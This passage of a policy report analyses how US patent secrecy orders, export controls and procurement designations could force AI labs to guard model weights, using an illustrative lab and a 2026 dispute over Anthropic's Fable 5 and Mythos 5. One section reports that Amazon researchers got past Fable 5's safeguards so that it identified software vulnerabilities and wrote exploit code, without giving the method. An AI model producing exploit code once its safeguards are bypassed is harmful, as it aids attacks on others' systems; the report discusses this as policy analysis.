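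If the Commissioner for Patents thinks publication might harm national security, he lets the defense agencies, including the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security, read the application. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* requires him to order the invention kept secret if one of them concludes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security."

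This test is easier to meet than the one for classification, which requires an official to identify or describe the expected damage. The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that nobody above the agency reviewed its opinion, and that agencies had delegated the decision to low-level officials. The patent office could do little more than point out that an invention was already public.

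The USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* describes three types of order.

| Type | When the government uses it | What the applicant may do |
|---|---|---|
| I | The application discloses critical technology with military or space uses | Use and share the invention, within export law, and seek patents in certain allied countries |
| II | The material is classified or classifiable, and the applicant has a security agreement with the Pentagon | Share it under the rules for classified contracts |
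| III | The other types do not fit | Disclose it to nobody without the Commissioner's written consent, although a permit often relaxes this |

A lab with a facility clearance could receive a Type II order, which would let it share the invention with cleared staff. Other labs would receive the stricter Type III order, unless the agency was concerned only about exports.

### What the applicant can and cannot do

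A secrecy order covers the invention in any form, not just the patent application. The company may not publish a paper about the invention or explain it to an employee who did not already know about it, unless the order or a permit allows this. It must also protect the material from unauthorized people. The Act restricts disclosure but does not stop the company from using the invention.

A company that needs to disclose its invention to someone else can petition for a permit, and the USPTO sends the petition to the defense agency for a decision. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that it will receive about 20 petitions a year to disclose an invention or modify an order, and five to lift an order. If the USPTO refuses to lift an order, the company has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The company can also ask whether the agency would lift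 the order if the company deleted the sensitive details, provided the remaining description was complete enough for a patent.

An order lasts one year, and the agency can have it renewed every year for as long as it finds that the national interest requires secrecy. In wartime, an order continues until a year after hostilities end, and in a national emergency, until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's 1950 emergency proclamation kept orders in force without annual review until March 1979, according to the House committee. Several national emergencies are in force today, but the USPTO still describes orders as lasting a year at a time.

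While a secrecy order is in force, the patent office examines the application as usual but does not grant a patent. Anyone who knows about the order and willfully discloses the invention without permission faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The applicant can also lose the right to a patent and any claim to compensation.

An inventor can claim compensation from the agency once the USPTO finds that it would have granted the patent but for the order. The agency can settle the claim, or pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair and leave the inventor to sue for the rest. The House committee called this right "more illusory than real." It counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, or about one per thousand orders. Defense agencies argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government did not buy the invention.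 They might likewise argue that a lab lost nothing because it could still use its method to train models.

The Act also prevents an inventor from avoiding an order by applying abroad first. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a license to seek a foreign patent, unless six months have passed since a US filing and no secrecy order applies. A US application counts as a request for the license. An inventor who applies abroad without a license can lose the US patent, and a willful violation carries the same criminal penalties as breaking a secrecy order.

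### How often the government uses it

At the end of September 2025, 6,543 secrecy orders were in force, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video discussion of patent law. Most were renewals of older orders. The total is higher than the 6,149 that the House committee reported for the end of 1958. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives USPTO figures for the years before 2025.

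| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

Private inventors, whom officials call "John Does," are people and companies working without government contracts. They received 76 of the 674 new orders in these five years, about 11 percent, and another 18 in fiscal 2025. Their share was much larger in fiscal 2018, when the Federation of American Scientists counted 43 such orders out of 85.

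The large increase in 2024 therefore does not show that the government is taking more interest in private technology. The Navy sponsored 168 of that year's orders and the NSA only two. Applying the Act to frontier labs would be an unusual use of a system built mostly for defense contractors. The system is also small. In a 2025 lawsuit, a former patent commissioner said that "only a few dozen" staff administer the Act, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

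### Two orders that did not last

In 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders on two civilian inventions in cryptography. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent an encryption device. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, and several partners had designed an inexpensive voice scrambler.

Both men took their cases to the press, and Davida's chancellor protested publicly. The government lifted the order on Davida's device in June and the one on Nicolai's in October. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, later called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because some of the material had already been published. The agency's reviewers had disagreed about Nicolai's scrambler, and Inman had at first sided with those who wanted it kept secret.

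Nestor quotes the NSA director as saying in 1979 that if the individual had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order." The government had restricted inventors who applied for patents but had no equivalent power over researchers who published without applying.

The episode also suggests that a weak order on a well-known lab would not last long. Davida and Nicolai got their orders lifted within months, and a frontier lab has many more lawyers and much better access to Congress. But the government withdrew these orders voluntarily, so they are little evidence of how a court would have ruled.

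A later challenge did reach a court, but the judge never decided whether the order violated the inventors' right to free speech. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic applied in 2007 to patent a way of protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. They sued the Air Force in May 2014, seeking compensation and arguing that the Act violated the First Amendment. By then the government had lifted the order, so the court held in September 2015 that they no longer had standing to make the free speech claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* records that the two sides settled that December for $63,000.

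Nestor points out that an inventor who obeys a secrecy order until it ends may then be too late to challenge it, but one who sues while it is in force may find that the government can keep the necessary evidence out of court. A lab could afford to sue while the order is in force, which would raise a serious question about whether the order was an unlawful prior restraint.

### What secrecy did to invention

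The economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 secrecy orders from the Second World War in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). He found that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended, but that they also made the inventions harder to commercialize and slowed later work that might have built on them. Companies that received orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

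Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues, in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023), compared inventions under secrecy orders with similar inventions that the government had not made secret. The secret ones led to much less follow-on invention. Part of the gap is expected because nobody can cite a patent they cannot see, but the researchers found the same pattern when they looked for later patents with similar text. The government does not choose which inventions to make secret at random, so the two groups may still differ in ways the matching did not remove.

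These results suggest that a secrecy order can slow the spread of an idea, which could help an official trying to keep a training method from a foreign competitor. But an order also slows the idea's spread to American researchers, including those who work on making models safe.

### The book and the barrel of paint

In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer explained to Congress why the Navy might want secrecy for a paint that kept ships' hulls clean. He said a patent application "is a book which tells the complete story," whereas someone given a barrel of the paint could not work out how to make it in any reasonable time.

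The Invention Secrecy Act was designed to protect written descriptions of inventions, but a thief who copies a model's weights can use the model without knowing how the lab trained it. The lab's patent application would also not contain the weights. It would describe a method or a design, and a trillion numbers are probably not a patentable invention in themselves.

Labs generally protect their weights and many of their training methods as trade secrets. The law protects a trade secret without a patent application, for as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Labs do patent some methods. Google holds a patent on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, but it published the design in 2017, within weeks of first applying. The government would have had to recognize the transformer's importance within those weeks to keep it secret.

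US law generally lets an inventor publish first and still apply for a patent up to a year later. Nestor argues that this has weakened the Act, since an order cannot make published information secret again.

### A training method the lab files

Suppose researchers at the illustrative lab discover a method that halves the computing power needed to train a model. Fifty of the 900 staff know about it. Thirty of them, including all the named inventors, are citizens, and 20 are not. The lab applies for a patent in January. In February the USPTO refers the application to the Pentagon, and in June the lab receives a Type III order without a permit.

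Between January and June, nothing in the Act would have stopped the lab from publishing the method. From June, the lab may not publish it or explain it to any of the other 850 employees without consent. This could seriously disrupt a large training run, which may need engineers from many teams.

The lab has to tell the 30 citizens about the order and the penalties for breaking it. The USPTO instructs the lab not to tell the other 20, who are foreign nationals, that the order exists, and to report who they are and when they learned about the invention. Since the Act punishes only people who know about the order, these 20 could describe the method to a competitor without violating the Act, although they might well break their employment contracts or other laws.

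Meanwhile, the lab can keep using the method and selling access to the resulting model. The weights stay in the same four data centers, with the same security as before. The government might argue that the weights are "material information" about the invention, which the Act also protects, but weights usually reveal little about how a lab trained them. The argument would be stronger if the application claimed the trained model as part of the invention, though the lab's patent lawyers could leave that claim out.

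### The same method, never filed

The Act does not require anyone to seek a patent, and if the lab never applies for one, the USPTO and the defense agencies have no application to review. The lab could share the method with a partner or post it online, and officials who wanted to prevent this would need another law.

A secrecy order on somebody else's application might not keep the illustrative lab's method secret either. A rival could independently discover the same method, apply for a patent and receive an order. The rival could not then disclose the method, but the lab, unaware of the order, could publish it without committing an offense under the Act.

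### Would wider use discourage filing?

The government could use the Act on AI more often by adding training methods to the screening list and referring more applications. The USPTO considered expanding the program in 2012, when it asked the public whether it should also withhold patents whose publication would harm economic security, but the Act still refers only to national security.

Labs would probably respond by filing fewer patent applications, as Gross found companies did after the Second World War. They would also give up less by not filing than most companies do, because a patent on a training method is hard to enforce. A rival would use the method inside its own data centers, where the patent owner cannot see it. A lab that keeps the method secret gives up exclusive rights against rivals who discover it independently, but those rights may not be worth much if the lab can't tell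 who is using the method.

Fewer filings could sometimes help security, because a method that a lab keeps secret is safer from foreign readers than one in a published patent. But the government would lose an early view of what labs were inventing, and it would have no say in how they protected the unfiled methods. The threat of secrecy orders might also lead a lab to publish a method immediately to prevent a rival from patenting it.

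Wider use of secrecy orders would therefore work best on companies that need patents, such as some makers of chips and security hardware, and worst on the labs whose secrets the government most wants to protect.

### The demands an order can support

The Act directly supports only withholding information, and only about inventions in a patent application. The government can use it to stop a lab from publishing a method the lab has tried to patent. The Act would rarely give the government grounds to stop the lab from releasing a model.

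An order also allows limited vetting, since the government can refuse to let the lab tell particular people about the invention, but it does not require the lab to remove anyone who already knows. The duty to protect the material is a very weak form of hardening, because it applies to information about the invention and would leave most copies of the weights where they are. The lab must report which foreign nationals know about the invention, but not how it guards its models, and the Act does not give the government power to supervise the lab.

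## Using export controls to decide who may reach the weights

Unlike secrecy orders, which depend on a lab applying for a patent, export law applies whether or not the lab files anything or works for the government. It can cover technology that a company developed with its own money and keeps private, and officials can impose a new restriction on one company by letter, with immediate effect. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic such a letter in June 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Washington had previously restricted exports of the chips used to train AI models, but never of a model itself.

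Export law mainly governs who may receive a technology, so it is a strong tool for cutting off foreign access but a much weaker one for making a lab protect its weights from thieves.

### What export law covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports to protect national security and support foreign policy. The president acts mostly through the Commerce Department, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) explains. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and companies need a license to send a listed item to certain countries or people. BIS can also require a license for an unlisted item because of who might use it or what they might use it for.

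The regulations cover goods, software and technology. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so it includes both a blueprint and an engineer's spoken explanation of it.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Because many controls cover only some countries, a company may need a license to share technology with a Chinese engineer but not with a Canadian one.

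A deemed export requires a "release," and BIS has read that word narrowly. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the technology. Applied to model weights, the rules probably work like this:

| What the lab does | Likely treatment |
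|---|---|
| Sends a copy of the weights to a data center abroad | Export |
| Lets a foreign engineer in California open and copy the weights | Deemed export |
| Leaves the weights on a server that the engineer could open but never does | No release, so no deemed export |
| Answers a prompt from a customer abroad | Not an export, under BIS's advice before June 2026 |
| Posts the weights online for anyone to download | Outside the regulations once published |

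Even an export needs a license only if some control covers the item, the destination, the recipient or the use.

### The exception for published material

The regulations exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. A lab that publishes its weights therefore generally removes them from export law. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that this exception gave Anthropic a plausible defense in June 2026, since the public had wide access to one of the two models. But Anthropic's customers could only send prompts to the model, not download it, so the argument is weak for the weights themselves.

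Commerce has narrowed the exception for published information before. It still controls some encryption software, and certain files for making guns on computer-controlled machines, even if they are available online. Commerce could write a similar rule for model weights, which would come close to a ban on open release. A lab would have a strong reason to make a free speech argument in court.

### Letters, licenses and limited review

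BIS can privately notify a company, through what officials call an is-informed letter, that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce fairly regularly uses these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, often before it publishes a broader rule.

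Willfully ignoring the requirement carries a maximum criminal penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, compared with one year and $10,000 under the Defense Production Act. Commerce can also bar a violator from exporting.

Congress exempted most actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that usually makes agencies invite public comment and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that an order goes beyond what Congress authorized or violates the Constitution, but it cannot rely on the usual complaint that the agency ignored evidence or failed to explain its decision.

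In section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, Congress requires agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, through a process that includes several departments and public notice. Commerce must then control those technologies, and it may start with interim controls such as is-informed letters.

When a company applies for a license, Commerce can refuse it, grant it, or grant it with conditions. The conditions would be most useful to an official who wants better security, because they can impose requirements that the export rules do not.

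### The control on model weights, 2025–2026

The Biden administration added model weights to the control list in January 2025, through a regulation usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The new control covered certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private (BIS 2025). It applied to those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting requirement. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the new entry as 4E091. The E classifies the weights as technology rather than software, which would be marked D, and this difference matters for deemed exports.

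Under the rule, a lab needed a license to send covered weights to most of the world. Companies based in the United States or some close allies could send them to many destinations without a license, but only if they stored the weights under specified security conditions. The rule also revised a program that lets approved data centers abroad receive advanced chips without individual licenses. That program had its own requirements for buildings, networks and staff.

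This was probably the closest the government has come to a binding security standard for commercial model weights. However, the conditions applied only to weights that a company wanted to keep abroad, so a lab that kept its weights in the United States had no new duty to store them more securely.

The conditions also never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. GAO concluded a year later that the rule was still legally in force because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce it was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the original rule, since the government has five years to bring a case.

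Commerce has since formally repealed the rule (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, December 2026). An official who wanted a general control on weights today would have to write a new rule.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

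The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic called the bypass narrow and later reported that all eight other models it tested, including one of its own small models, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so outsiders could repeat the test.

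On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before exporting or transferring either model, or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

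The order did not cover American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed with the order. It argued that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially halt new releases, and that the government should block unsafe models only through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

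Commerce based the letter mainly on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) covers interim controls for emerging technologies. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

Neither fits the order well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using that concern to require a license for every foreign person in the world, including people with no connection to military intelligence.

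### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a license. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 US institutions were on the list, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

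Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the license requirements, and to revise the list of approved organizations "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models four days later. "A license is no longer required," Lutnick wrote on X, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. By then it had trained a new filter. Anthropic said that in over 99 percent of cases the filter blocked the technique Amazon had found, but that it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models.

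The episode lasted less than three weeks. The reported text of Lutnick's letters did not require Anthropic to move its weights, encrypt them differently or limit which Americans could copy them. But the order shows that export law can change a frontier lab's behavior within hours, which no other power described so far has done.

### Questions from Congress and Commerce's answer

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. They also asked what evidence pointed to military intelligence use, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

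If section 4817 allows interim controls only on technologies that the agencies have already identified, Commerce could not use it to control a three-day-old model unless the agencies had identified a broader category that included it.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications, but Kessler said BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way on is-informed letters. He denied that Commerce had acted because of a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and said the order reflected the government's own evaluation of the risks.

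Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

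Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23. The American company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials," which Congress has protected from some emergency controls.

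Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether Commerce had the power to issue the order, so another lab could raise the same arguments, and Commerce could send the same kind of letter again.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

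Legion's case would probably have depended on what a user receives. A person who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives an answer, but not the weights, the architecture or the code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

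In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. This suggests the House thought Commerce did not already have that power, although Congress sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt.

The government could argue that access to a model gradually gives away what makes it valuable, because users can distill it by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this.

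The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but excludes object code, which computers run. Handing over object code is not a release, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, recover some source code from it. By the same reasoning, answering a prompt should not count as a release just because the answers could be used for distillation. The comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation may be much easier to automate.

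The government's best reply builds on Rozenshtein's point that a model's answer might itself be technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item. The control list already includes some technology for developing software that breaks into computers. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user detailed instructions for building such software, it would transfer them just as an engineer's email would. Commerce could then argue that it had to block foreign access until Anthropic's filters worked reliably.

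This could justify restricting dangerous answers, perhaps even an entire model if its filters had failed badly. But Lutnick's order covered all use of both models. According to Mayer Brown, the order did not identify which controlled items the models would help anyone develop, produce or use. Most people who lost access were not asking for anything related to hacking.

The government could also restrict access without relying on the definition of "export." The regulations separately restrict what Americans may do to support military intelligence services in countries such as China, including performing services for them. Commerce could use this restriction to stop a lab from serving a known Chinese military customer, whether or not a model's answer counts as an export, but could not use it to ban users in Canada.

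In November 2026 Commerce used controls on chips to restrict another kind of remote access, to computing power rather than to a lab's model. BIS (2026) said its new rule was meant to stop people from using data centers in third countries to avoid limits on chip shipments. Under the rule, companies need a license to use advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to firms headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

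### Why weights are a stronger case

Export law fits the weights much better than it fits prompts, because someone who receives a copy of the weights has the technology itself. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls. Even the Harvard Law Review essay, which doubts that prompts are exports, accepts that access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

Although it was repealed, the 2025 rule also helps the government. In it, BIS explained why it thought advanced weights needed control and classified them as technology, and no court ruled this unlawful. Commerce could issue a similar control without the limits on chip sales that made the original rule unpopular with industry.

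A lab's best counterargument is that weights resemble object code because a computer can use them but a person cannot usefully read them. If a court agreed, showing the weights to a foreign employee in California would not be a deemed export, though sending them abroad would still be an export. The government could answer that the weights are the product of training and contain nearly everything a competitor would want to reproduce. This second argument seems stronger, but no court has decided the question.

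A control on weights would hardly affect ordinary customers, because they never receive the file. It would mostly affect the lab's foreign employees, foreign partners that host the model, and data centers abroad.

### The illustrative lab's 240 foreign employees

Suppose Commerce sent the illustrative lab a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its weights. The lab would have to cut off 240 of the 900 people who have access. The other 660, who are US citizens and permanent residents, could continue as before. If one of them copied the weights to a personal laptop and left it in a car, the lab would probably not have violated the order.

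The order would not require better storage either. A lab that locked out its foreign staff could still keep the weights on an ordinary server in each of its four data centers. If foreign hackers then stole the weights, the hackers would have exported them illegally. The lab might be liable if it had knowingly helped them, but carelessness alone does not usually count as an export.

BIS's narrow view of "release" adds to the problem because, if potential access is not a release, a lab could arguably leave the weights where foreign employees could open them, provided that none did. A cautious lab would avoid this, since it would have to prove that none of them had opened the weights. Even then, the order would restrict what particular people saw rather than require the lab to make the weights harder to steal.

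Losing 240 people could make the lab less secure, because some of them might be engineers who monitor its networks or build its safeguards. Rozenshtein warned that a control like the one on Anthropic might shut out the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the order on Mythos 5.

In the illustrative lab, a ban on foreign nationals would affect 27 percent of the staff with access, which is a large loss. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such a ban would keep most engineers at American labs away from their labs' best models, and they cite figures showing that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad. That share overstates the effect, because many people born abroad have become citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not treat as foreign persons.

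The day after Anthropic shut down its models, the Chinese lab Z.ai released one that anyone could download and advertised it as free of borders. The order did not cause the release, which Z.ai must have been preparing for some time, but it gave foreign customers a new reason to want a model that Washington could not switch off. A control limited to weights would give them much less reason to worry about losing access.

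### Turning a license into a security mandate

Commerce could offer the lab a way to keep its foreign staff. It could grant a license for all 240 people on condition that the lab protect the weights properly. The license might require the lab to:

- keep every copy of the weights at SL4 within nine months
- let only named employees read them, and record each time anyone does
- run background checks on everyone with access, including citizens
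- report attempted thefts within a day and admit Commerce's inspectors.

Security terms are normal in export licensing. Companies that apply for deemed-export licenses already explain how they will keep a foreign employee from seeing technology the license does not cover. Commerce would ask labs for the same sort of plan on a much larger scale. The Defense Department, which reviews license applications, could suggest the technical standard.

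The lab could object that some of these conditions have nothing to do with the 240 people, since a background check on a citizen in Ohio does not make a release to a Canadian in California any safer. The government would reply that it cannot responsibly allow more people to access a file that the lab stores badly. This argument is better than the one for extending a rated order to commercial copies, because here the lab is asking for permission, which the government may refuse. The exemption from ordinary judicial review would also help the government.

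The lab would then have to decide whether the license was worth the price. If SL4 cost $300 million, the lab would be paying $1.25 million for each foreign employee it kept:

$300 million ÷ 240 = $1.25 million

A lab might well pay that to keep good researchers. If it had only 24 foreign employees with access, the price would be $12.5 million per employee, and it would probably move most of them to other work. A lab staffed entirely by citizens and permanent residents would not need the license. The government would therefore have the least leverage over labs that had already removed their foreign staff, however poor their security was.

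A control limited to certain countries would have the same effect. If it covered China and Russia, and only 30 of the 240 came from those countries, the lab could reassign those 30 and ignore the security conditions.

Commerce would have more leverage over a lab that wanted to expand abroad. If the illustrative lab planned to open a fifth data center in Norway, it would have to export a copy of the weights, and Commerce could require SL4 there before allowing the export. Commerce could also require SL4 at the four American sites, on the grounds that a thief could steal the same weights from whichever site was least secure. The lab could avoid these conditions by building the fifth data center in Texas instead.

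The export regulations already give labs a reason to encrypt their weights. Sending unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if strong encryption protects it all the way from sender to recipient and neither of them stores it in certain hostile countries. A lab can therefore move or back up encrypted weights through foreign networks, but the normal rules apply once a foreign person can decrypt them.

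### Sanctions and emergency powers

After declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind sanctions orders, to block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. A president could therefore use IEEPA to stop a lab from serving particular foreign customers without having to show that a model's answer to a prompt is an export.

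IEEPA has a limit that the Export Control Reform Act lacks. In 1988 and again in 1994, Congress barred the president from using it to regulate trade in "information or informational materials," such as books, films and recordings. A lab could argue that a model's answers, and perhaps its published weights, qualify. The argument seems stronger for answers, which people read, than for a file of numbers that the lab keeps private. The government would also have to reconcile any new use of IEEPA with the Supreme Court's ruling on President Trump's tariffs.

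The statute is a poor basis for an order on how a lab stores its weights, because an American company keeping its own file on its own server is not engaged in a foreign transaction. If the company has a foreign investor or customer, the government might argue that a foreigner has an interest in the property, but it would be strange for the president's power to regulate the company's network to depend on a small foreign shareholding.

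The government can instead sanction the thief. A 2015 executive order, since amended, allows Treasury to freeze the assets of people who steal trade secrets through major cyberattacks, or who knowingly benefit from the theft. This might discourage a foreign company from openly selling a stolen model, but it would do little to stop an intelligence service from using one in secret.

President Trump's Executive Order 13873, issued in 2019, also rests on IEEPA. It lets Commerce block transactions in information technology designed, made or supplied by companies that foreign adversaries own or control. The order mostly covers equipment and services coming into the United States, so it is a bad fit for the restrictions on Anthropic, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. But Commerce could use it to keep Chinese-made network equipment or remote management software out of the data centers that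 hold a lab's weights.

### Which of the five demands it reaches

Export controls give the government its clearest power to make an unwilling lab withhold something. Commerce can act within a day to forbid a lab from sending its weights abroad or giving them to foreign persons. It cannot easily stop the lab from publishing them unless it first narrows the exception for published material. Commerce also has to know that a model exists before it can restrict it. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor to Mythos in late June, which the June 12 letter did not cover, so foreign employees could have used it freely.

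Under a deemed-export rule, vetting is by nationality, which is a crude guide to who might steal the weights. Commerce can refine this by licensing trusted foreign employees individually, but it can require checks on US citizens only by making them a condition of a license.

Commerce would have to rely almost entirely on license conditions to make a lab improve its security, so this works only if the lab wants a license enough to accept them. Requiring a lab to report is somewhat easier, because Commerce can demand records and inspect premises to enforce export rules. It could therefore ask who has opened the weights and where the lab has sent them. A full review of the lab's defenses against theft would go beyond enforcing those rules unless a license called for it.

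Export law gives the government little power to supervise a lab that has done nothing wrong, but a violation can let it demand much more oversight. In 2018 Commerce cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American suppliers for breaking the terms of an earlier settlement over illegal exports. To get the ban lifted, ZTE paid $1 billion and agreed to accept, for ten years, a team of compliance officers chosen by BIS and answerable to it. A lab caught releasing controlled weights might accept similar terms to avoid losing its foreign business.

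## Obtaining agreement under pressure

ZTE accepted ten years of outside monitoring because the Commerce Department could cut it off from its suppliers. Officials can bargain the same way with a lab that has broken no law if they control something the lab wants. That might be military contracts, access to foreign customers, classified warnings about hackers, or simply good relations with the president.

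Bargaining is attractive because the authorities described so far give officials no clear power to make an unwilling lab store its commercial weights more securely, and they don't need that power if the lab agrees. In 2026 the Trump administration tried both threats and voluntary agreements, but neither had much to do with theft.

### What a supply-chain risk designation permits

The government's harshest threat in 2026, apart from export controls and the Defense Production Act, was a supply-chain risk designation, a procurement finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from certain government systems. *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, a Chinese news report by 杨, notes that the government normally uses such findings against companies from countries it considers adversaries.

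Two statutes provide the power, and the differences between them later decided much of the litigation.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary and the heads of the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that the agency buys, including cloud services |
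| Source of the risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert the system | Any person who may sabotage or manipulate the product, or extract data from it |
| Advance notice to the company | Not in the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

Under either statute, the official must find in writing that using the power is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The official must also notify Congress. The agency can then refuse to buy from the company and tell its contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor on the affected work. It cannot stop the company from selling to the public, and it gets no power over how the company runs its business.

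### The designation of Anthropic

Before the dispute, the Pentagon trusted Anthropic with some of its most sensitive work. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's industrial security agency had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

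When the Pentagon asked Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to drop its restrictions on military use, the company gave up most of them but kept the two bans that led to the February ultimatum. The bans were promises in a contract that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and the company could not directly see what the military did with the model.

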